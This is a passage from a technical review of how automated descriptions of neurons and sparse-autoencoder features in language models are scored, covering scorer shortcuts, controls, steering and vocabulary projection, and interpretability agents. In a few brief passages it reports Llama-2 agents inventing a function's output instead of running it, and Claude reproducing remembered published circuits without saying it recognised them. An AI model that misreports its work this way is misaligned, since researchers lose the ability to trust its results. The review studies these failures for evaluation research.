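Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the activations and a published version of the code. The rule also requires the number of marks that non-activating passages get. A variant that doesn't use this number accepts every passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in the run. On 500 further features, this variant scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma features, the difference was too uncertain to tell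 which scored higher.

Other test sets have different giveaways. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. On a smaller set of these features, the rule scored 0.72, while Llama 3.1 8B, given the descriptions, scored 0.39. The current version of Delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating passage. Only 4% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978.

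OpenAI's files for the neurons of GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for everything else gives a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw that order, so it couldn't have used it. The comparison shows that matching GPT-4's score takes little knowledge of individual tokens.

A scorer doesn't necessarily use a giveaway in the passages. To test this, Chen gave the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models behind the stored scores, had scored 0.861 on the original passages, and its score changed by only 0.001. It was presumably reading the passages rather than counting marks. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' result that a random description scored 0.51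 on fuzzing.

The evidence is less reassuring for the other stored scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Those passages may be harder to judge, although Llama's acceptance rate dropped by only 4 points on them. Google has retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not rerun it with the new marks.

Scorers trained for the job may be more likely to produce high scores that don't reflect the description. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens trigger activation. Without descriptions, the model reached 83% of the score it reached with them.

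None of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. For two Gemma SAEs with a published fuzzing gap of 0.03, matching the marks changed the gap by 0.004. Chen also ranked 49 features by their simulation scores on the stored passages and again on passages cut from ordinary text at random positions, and the two rankings correlated at 0.73. The planned test found no sign that the position of the strongest token was distorting the ranking. But when Chen added such a distortion for half of a similar set of features, the test missed it every time, so its failure to find one in the real data is weak evidence that none exists. The results give firmer support to a conclusion about absolute scores, which is that a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little unless we know what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same passages.

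### Making the description worse on purpose

A useful score should fall when the description gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. If one checks only whether the description fits the pictures on which the neuron fires, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score. If one checks only whether the neuron fires on the pictures that fit the description, "dog" gets a perfect score too. Intersection over union, the measure that Network Dissection used, gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

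The full tests change the labels that record which inputs fit the description. One test removes half the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The other doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which each score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language models.

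| Score | Description too narrow | Description too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that the description covers | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Share of described inputs that cause firing | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of the two shares above) | 93.7 | 99.8 |
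| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 |

Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, is often high even when a description is too broad, because most units fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and its description covers all of those passages plus an equal number on which the feature is silent. The description correctly accepts every activating passage and rejects 998 of every 999 others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. But half the passages it covers don't activate the feature, and this shows up in both the F1 score, which is 0.67, and the correlation, which is about 0.71.

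The test needs either hard non-activating passages or activating passages that are as rare as in real text. For this feature, the second option would take many thousands of passages. Changing the formula alone isn't enough, because F1 would probably also be close to 1 on 100 activating and 100 random passages.

The study also tested the scores on neurons whose correct descriptions are known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. It scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and measured how well the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones (1 is perfect). Correlation reached 0.88 when computed over all inputs and 0.66 over top-and-random inputs. Choi and colleagues tested mostly on top passages, so their finding that automated descriptions slightly outscored an expert's should be read with some caution.

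Passing both damage tests is a minimum requirement. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* notes, for example, that cosine similarity passes but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Controls to run with a score

A study that reports description scores can check them with the following controls, listed roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

- Score some rules that ignore the description. They can use the number and position of the marks, the position of a token in its passage and the order of the passages. This takes no calls to a language model. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a description only if the scorer beats every such rule with the right description and fails to beat them with a wrong one. If a rule does well, it's better to rebuild the passages than to subtract the rule's score, because the scorer may not have used the same cue.

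- Shuffle the descriptions, so that the scorer judges each feature's passages using the description of another feature. The score should fall to chance. On ordinary text cut at random positions, Jev, a commercial model that Chen used as a simulator, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. A shuffled description is usually about something quite different, so this control can't show whether the right one is precise.

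- Use a scorer from a different family than the explainer, at least on a sample. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues each used one model for both jobs. Such a model might understand its own phrasing in a way that other readers wouldn't, or repeat its own misreading. The danger may be small in practice. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash gave its own descriptions of Pythia features an average detection score of 0.643 and GPT-4o-mini's descriptions 0.637. But that is one pair of models and one kind of test.

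- Include hard non-activating examples, and report the results on them separately. Someone has to run the subject model on each candidate to confirm that the feature stays silent, since a passage chosen only because it looks wrong may turn out to activate it.

- Repeat the whole procedure on a random network. The random weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that a model restored to its state before training differed from the trained model in more ways than scale-matched random versions did. This control requires a new SAE, and each of those that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU. It only has to be done once for a given model and pipeline, and comparing features that fire on similar numbers of tokens makes the result much more informative than comparing the two averages.

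## Testing what the unit does to the model's output

A description can predict exactly when a unit fires and still miss what the unit does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on phrases such as "a full out bidding war". From passages like this, an explainer described the feature as being about bidding in a competitive context. But the feature makes the word "war" and its translations more likely. It seems to supply "war" in business and social contexts, as in trade wars and culture wars, and one has to look at both its inputs and its outputs to see this.

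A unit's input and output sides can differ because separate weights control them. A neuron's incoming weights determine its activation a. Its outgoing weights form a fixed vector w, and each time the neuron fires, it adds aw to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". In an SAE feature, the encoder direction corresponds to the incoming weights and the decoder direction to the outgoing weights.

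Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores measure only how well an explanation matches the inputs that activate a unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several such scores and one based on intervention.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. If a feature has activation z and decoder direction d, the researcher subtracts zd from the activation vector at that layer and runs the later layers as usual. The part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, so any change in the output comes from removing the feature. Removing the hypothetical feature for recordings in the middle of a crime report should make "footage" a less likely next word. If the output doesn't change, the prediction didn't depend on the feature, although another unit may have supplied the same information.

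Steering adds a multiple of d, or holds the unit's activation at a chosen high value, often on text where the unit would otherwise be inactive. This shows how the unit can change the model's output, but its effect at normal strength may be different.

Swapping activations tests a more specific claim than ablation does. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". A researcher records the neuron's activation while the model processes "The year after 2000 is", then inserts that value while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Ablation could show that the answer gets worse without the neuron, but not that the neuron carries the year.

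### The first strict test of OpenAI's descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used swaps to test the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It first checked, more strictly than OpenAI had, whether the descriptions matched when the neurons fire. The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description.

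The neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that made them fire matched those descriptions. The resulting F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

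The study also calculated that the random excerpts in OpenAI's test would rarely expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

The test behind these error rates was somewhat strict, because the study counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had seen only the strongest activations when it wrote the descriptions. This doesn't explain why some neurons failed to fire at all on words that fit their descriptions.

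The researchers swapped neuron activations between pairs of inputs to test whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. They chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 80,000 of the descriptions, and tasks that depend on them, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" or converting miles to kilometres. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. The score was the share of input pairs for which the model then gave the other input's answer.

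On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The neurons chosen for numbers did better than random, but still far worse than neurons whose activations correlated with the concept's tokens in the test inputs. Swapping a whole layer changed the answers, especially in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answers.

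The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used the test inputs, but it still shows that there were influential neurons to find and that the descriptions were little help in finding them. A neuron can also fail a swap even if the model relies on it. For example, a neuron that detects that a number is present but not which one would have similar activations on both inputs, so swapping them would change little.

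Later work has had more success with neurons. Arora and colleagues controlled a model's answers on a task using a small set of about a hundred, but they chose these neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, not by their descriptions.

### Reading the effect from the weights

Interventions require running the model, often many times. A cheaper method estimates a unit's effect from its output vector alone. At the end of a language model, a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix directly to a unit's output vector v:

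logits = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step. The highest entries show which tokens the unit promotes, and the lowest show which ones it suppresses. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text.

The method treats v as if it went straight to the end of the model, ignoring what later layers do with it, so it should work best in late layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the method gives a clear result. They counted a feature as tied to tokens if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers met these criteria on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer.

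Features in the early layers were easier to understand from the input side. Liu and Deng multiplied each encoder direction by the table of token embeddings to see which tokens should make the feature fire. Many features in the first layers passed this version of the test, but hardly any did after the first third of the model.

In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features passed the output-side test, with the most in the first and last layers. Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output tokens, so a feature in an early layer that only detects a token can look as if it predicts that token. The percentages depend on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers changed little when they tried other cutoffs.

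They checked the projections by ablation. In each layer they tested, they removed each of 100 features tied to tokens, using the text that activated it most. For comparison, they removed a feature not tied to tokens that had the same size of effect on the activation vector at the same position. The median change in the logit ranged across layers from 0.8 to 7.1 for the features tied to tokens and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

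This is good evidence that the projection is right when it gives a clear result, at least where the feature fires strongly. For most Gemma features, it gives no clear result. Some of these features may act by changing which earlier tokens the next layer's attention heads draw on, which a list of promoted words would not show.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, accounts for the later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a computation would change if each input changed slightly. Averaging these matrices over many token positions gives one linear map per layer, which researchers can apply to a vector much as they apply the unembedding. Ayonrinde and Lindsey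 (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their revised lens sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the ones that give poor readings.

### One output for unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to the output vectors of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found a neuron in layer 28 that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description in Choi and colleagues' database does not mention John.

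One word, "John", is enough to describe this neuron's effect on the output, though someone who looked only at the text that makes it fire might well call it polysemantic or settle for a vague description. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so its contribution points along −w. Anyone who read only the tokens that w promotes would miss this effect.

Neurons can fire on unrelated inputs, yet Shone and Dunlap found that they added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Neurons like this one help explain how both can be true. The 1% figure depends on what counts as one concept. The password tool and the evangelist share only a name, so this neuron has a single meaning if we describe it by the word it adds, but not if we describe it by what the word refers to.

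They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that a description of what a neuron adds doesn't have to be specific to its layer. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Removing a single neuron may therefore have little visible effect even if the description of its output is clear and correct, much as single swaps had no effect in GPT-2 XL.

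### Descriptions built from outputs

If a projection shows which tokens a unit promotes, an explainer can use those tokens as evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the top and bottom 50 tokens from a unit's vocabulary projection and asked for a description. In a second method, they ran the unit's model on 32 random passages while holding the unit at a high activation, then gave the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most. They compared the resulting descriptions with ordinary ones based on passages that activate the unit, for about 10,700 SAE features and neurons in four models.

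Each description had to pass two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. If the unit did not activate on any of the ten, the description failed, which is presumably why some pass rates are far below 50%. In the output test, the researchers had the subject model continue openings such as "I think that" while they steered the unit, then repeated this with two random units. Gemini had to choose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

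The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream features | Gemma 2 2B, MLP features | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
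| Changes in output | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, as one description | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Activating passages gave the best single-source descriptions on the input test in every column. The other two sources usually did better on the output test, except on Llama's residual stream features, where activating passages beat the vocabulary projection by 8 points. Choi and colleagues' best-of-many method raised the input figure for neurons to 90% but the output figure only to 39%.

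Combining the sources helped most with Gemma's residual stream features, where it improved both results by 8 to 10 points over the best single source. Evidence about outputs improved even the input test, which is a little surprising. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the writer more chances to include at least one word that activates the unit. If so, part of the gain comes from length. Simply joining the three descriptions did best on the output test for SAE features but lowered the input test score for Gemma's MLP features by 19 points.

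None of the methods did well on the output test for neurons, with pass rates of 37% to 46% when guessing would get 33%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think units in MLP layers are harder to steer because these layers change the residual stream gradually. They also call the test "fairly noisy". The test shares a weakness with detection tests that use random passages. Because the two other units are random, a description as vague as "conflict" could still pick out the texts about war.

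The researchers read 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. The input and output descriptions were similar in 41 pairs. In 23, the output description was a more general form of the input description. For example, one feature fires on information about bird species and promotes words about birdwatching. In another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in the other 13 they had no clear relation.

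Output evidence can also be used to describe features with no activating passages. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built test inputs from their output descriptions and promoted tokens. These inputs activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successes came from inputs that contained only the beginning-of-text marker and a single token, so it isn't clear how often these features would fire in ordinary text.

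### Choosing features for an intervention

People often choose which features to steer or remove by looking for ones whose activations go along with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether this predicts what the intervention will do. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but the reason behind it applies generally.

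Suppose two entries of an activation vector are always equal and the model uses only the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone has no effect on the output. You can't discover this by running the model on more text of the same kind, because the two entries will still be equal. SAEs can create similar situations when splitting or absorption spreads one concept over several features that fire together.

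The gradient of the output provides the missing information. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations and F is the output, the first-order estimate of its effect, averaged over prompts, is

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

The gradient ∇F measures how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient estimate got the direction of the change right in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, fitted to predict the output from the feature's activation across prompts, was right in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the activation at the last token. If a feature never fired there, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a mistake.

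Sets of features selected using the gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The experiments covered eleven fairly simple tasks and one layer in each of four models.

Searching a catalogue for descriptions that match a behaviour also selects features by when they fire, so the same doubt applies. It seems sensible to use the descriptions to find candidates, rank them by the gradient, and then intervene on the top few.

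### The limits of steering as evidence

Steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly makes the output incoherent. The right activation value differs between units, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted it to reach a target KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's next-token probabilities are from the unsteered ones. They aimed for divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, to get a noticeable effect without making the text too noisy to judge. Incoherent text may hide a real effect. It may also repeat a promoted word so often that a judge easily matches it to the description, although the unit never causes such repetition in normal use.

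A steered model can produce readable output even when its activations are ones it would never reach by itself. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient predicted the direction of nearly every steering effect at a feature's maximum observed activation. At five times that strength, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. In an extreme case, Hewitt's vector steered a model towards four different tasks at four strengths. An output description should therefore include the range of strengths tested, which should cover the unit's normal range.

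A steering result can also be an accident of testing many units. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a unit that does nothing relevant, about 500 of 10,000 such units will pass. Repeating the test on new prompts will remove most of these. Steering with random directions at the same KL divergence also helps, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change what the model writes.

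## Letting an agent design the experiments

In a one-shot pipeline, the explainer doesn't choose its evidence. If the forty passages fit two descriptions equally well, it can't get another that would distinguish them. An interpretability agent can, because it is a language model that chooses an experiment on the unit, reads the result, and then either chooses another experiment or writes a final description. Agents of this kind produced Goodfire's neuron descriptions.

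### Tools, rounds and stopping rules

The prompt lists functions that the agent may call, such as one that runs a sentence through the subject model and returns the unit's activation on each token. When the agent writes a call, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, so the agent can use that result when writing its next message.

An agent's tools limit what it can find out. If it can only submit text and read activations, it can learn when a unit fires but not what the unit does to the output. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent with more tools for studying attention heads and MLP layers. It can look up which earlier tokens a head attends to, project the head's output onto the vocabulary, and swap in a component's output from another prompt.

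In each round, this agent interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes new experiments with a reason for each. The agent itself decides when it has done enough research, and stops by writing a final hypothesis without requesting more experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use an external rule to stop their agent after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same description stays on top, its average rank has barely improved, and new texts reveal no further mistakes.

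### Four rounds on a hidden concept

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has found it. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by writing more than 2,000 functions themselves and having agents experiment on them. Some transform numbers or strings. Others imitate a neuron by taking a word and returning a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the word relates to a hidden concept.

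In one run with GPT-4 as the agent, the hidden concept was road transport:

| Round | Words the agent tried | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98, the others near 0 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41, the others near 0 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13, the others near 0 |
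| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54, the others near 0 |

The first round was a blind search, and it helped that "car" is such a common word. After the second, the agent's hypothesis was transport. The third round ruled out transport in general, because "boat" scored almost zero, and also ruled out moving about on foot. The next hypothesis was ground transport, which the agent compared with travel by air, sea and space in the fourth round. Its final description was "selective for ground transportation vehicles".

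This is close, but the agent didn't follow up on a hint that the concept was about roads, which was that a train is a ground vehicle but scored only 0.13. It also never tried a word for a road, such as "motorway", so it couldn't know whether the function responds to more than vehicles. One more round of experiments could have addressed both gaps.

In another run, GPT-4 chose good experiments but misread the results. The function was about 9.7 for low numbers and 0.7 for high ones, with most of the drop between 4 and 8. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported that the drop was between −6 and 0, even though its first experiment had returned 9.7 at 0. Readers can spot this error in the transcript, but not from the description alone.

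Schwettmann and colleagues compared agents that designed their own experiments with models that saw only prepared examples, and with agents that started from those examples. They prepared ten inputs for each function, two of them related to it. They scored each description by having another model choose which of three test cases fitted it, so guessing would score about 0.33.

| Function and model | Examples only | Experiments only | Examples, then experiments |
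|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concept, GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Hidden concept, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Factual relation, GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Factual relation, GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

For hidden concepts, the agents did much worse with experiments alone than with two relevant examples. They tended to start by testing words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help if the concept is arachnids. Once GPT-4 had the examples, experiments didn't improve its score. Experiments did help with factual relations, such as a function that returns a country's capital except for countries in one region. This is probably because an exception is easy to miss in a few examples, but an agent that knows the rule can easily look for one.

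The GPT-4 agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the benchmark's functions. Llama-2 often made up a function's output instead of running it. Both models are old now, but later systems still usually apply the main lesson, which is to start from the inputs that activate a unit most.

### Generated and edited images

To test a vision unit, the agent needs pictures that differ in only one respect, and collections of photographs seldom contain them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V that can make its own. It first retrieves the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, then writes instructions for an image generator and an image editor. If a neuron fires on a dog in a bow tie, MAIA can generate a picture of a child in a bow tie, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

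Once an agent has settled on an explanation, that explanation may bias how it interprets images. MAIA can therefore get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that isn't given the earlier hypotheses.

To test MAIA against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues used an object detector to build 85 artificial neurons. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true description and chose which of two proposed descriptions matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the earlier captioning method, 73% of the time, and to those of human experts 53% of the time. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, and with so small a sample, 53% means that MAIA and the experts were about level. The test used only concepts simple enough for the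 detector to recognise, and real neurons can be harder to describe.

MAIA did better with both photographs and generated images than with either alone, and it improved with a stronger image generator. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, so the agent could draw a conclusion from an image that didn't show the change it had requested. Rott Shaham and colleagues also found that MAIA drew conclusions from small samples and still needed a person to catch its confirmation bias.

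MAIA's most practical result was improving a classifier for four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle, and the test pictures paired them differently. MAIA examined 50 neurons from the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only these neurons was right on 83.7% of the test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original. Choosing neurons by MILAN's descriptions gave 78.6%, and choosing 22 by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%. The statistical method reached 86.5%, better than MAIA, when it could use a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds, so MAIA's experiments were most useful when no such set was available. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later vision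 agent that builds on MAIA's tools.

### Several hypotheses for each feature

SAGE, the system that Han and colleagues used to correct the "n't" label, applies this approach to SAE features. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate it. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis and measures how strongly the feature activates. Based on the result, it accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. It can accept more than one hypothesis, so a polysemantic feature can have several descriptions.

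Some of the resulting descriptions are very specific. One, for a feature in Qwen3-4B, lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The passages that activate the feature most strongly couldn't have shown those exclusions.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for both methods. In the first test, a model wrote new sentences from each description, and a sentence succeeded if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. Averaged over the twelve layers, the success rate was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The second test measured the correlation between real and simulated activations on passages that neither method had used. The correlation was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

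The first measure is nearly the same as SAGE's own experiments. SAGE had already written sentences from its descriptions and discarded the descriptions that failed, while Neuronpedia's descriptions had not been tested this way. Like other tests based on writing new text, the measure also favours narrow descriptions. The second measure is a fairer comparison and shows a smaller gain, with none in one layer of Qwen3-4B. With ten features per layer, I wouldn't conclude much from any single layer, but the overall direction is consistent.

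### An agent that also looks for features

All these systems start with a unit that somebody has already chosen. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, has a second loop that searches for features to explain. The user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, and supplies prompts in Spanish and in other languages. For every feature, the software tests whether activations are higher in one group than in the rest, and corrects for the number of features tested. It also requires the difference to be large enough in practice, using Cohen's d:

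d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / s

Here ā₊ and ā₋ are the feature's average activations in the two groups, and s is their pooled standard deviation. The cutoff is 0.3.

That is a low threshold, and a language model then screens the candidates. The model kept 30 of 753 candidates for Germanic languages and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic ones, so most of the selection depends on its judgement rather than the statistics.

The search also works on neurons. In a small transformer trained on Python code, it found two of four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand, in under two minutes instead of about a day. It can find only features that distinguish the prompt groups someone thought to make. One of the neurons it missed fires on both single and double quotation marks, so it didn't stand out when the groups separated the two kinds.

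The other loop improves the descriptions. For each description, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It orders competing descriptions by their average rank on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores, and revises them where they did worst. The agent corrected the label on the French feature this way.

Four rounds of revision gave each feature four new descriptions alongside the original. One of the revised descriptions ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time, so the results for Claude and Gemini are about what chance would give, and the result for GPT-4o mini is worse. These results therefore don't show the consistent improvement over the original description that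 Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report. A better test would compare the original with the final revision alone, on new passages.

The scores are also noisy. Two of the revised descriptions of the French feature were almost the same, both describing it as a detector of informal French in discussions of technology. One had a d of 2.24 and the other had −0.72. The negative score means that the feature activated less on the texts that should have activated it than on the texts that should not. Because the descriptions were so similar, most of the gap probably came from which texts the model happened to write.

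### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuit analyses in which researchers had described what each component does and grouped the components by function. The best known is of a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies indirect objects. For example, when a prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Another analysis covers the same task in Pythia-160M. The remaining four cover comparing years, forming acronyms, recalling the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box.

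The agent was Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it got 20 prompts from the task and some initial results, then ran its own experiments. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published roles.

One of the components was head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which the original researchers called a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. In the initial results, the head attended to the person who wasn't giving anything, so the agent suggested five explanations, including a special role in sentences about giving and a simple preference for names in certain positions. The agent tried other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), changed the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced people with companies. It concluded that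 the head finds the human recipient of an action and fails on things that aren't human.

The agent went well beyond the original prompts, but its description attributes the choice between the names to this head. According to the published analysis, heads in earlier layers make that choice possible by steering the name movers away from the repeated name. An agent that studies one component at a time can easily attribute the work of several components to the one it is studying.

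For comparison, a one-shot version of the system ran all the same tools, using prompts from the task and randomly chosen replacements, and gave Claude the results in a single prompt. It did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the published descriptions, but neither matched them consistently. This suggests that choosing the experiments adds little when standard ones already cover the question. It doesn't show that experiments are useless, because the one-shot version had experimental results too, including interventions. The scoring also didn't reward finding out how a head behaves outside the task's prompts, which was the main thing the agent did differently.

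### What the model already knew

Another problem with using published circuits is that the models may already remember them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, without giving it tools or web access, it listed the heads by number and named exactly the right ones for four of the published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit.

This was hard to notice from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, although one from the one-shot system used "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published answers perfectly. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the research, but it guessed a procedure much like the published one. A sensible guess can score well here because there are few ways to find the contents of a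 box in a sentence.

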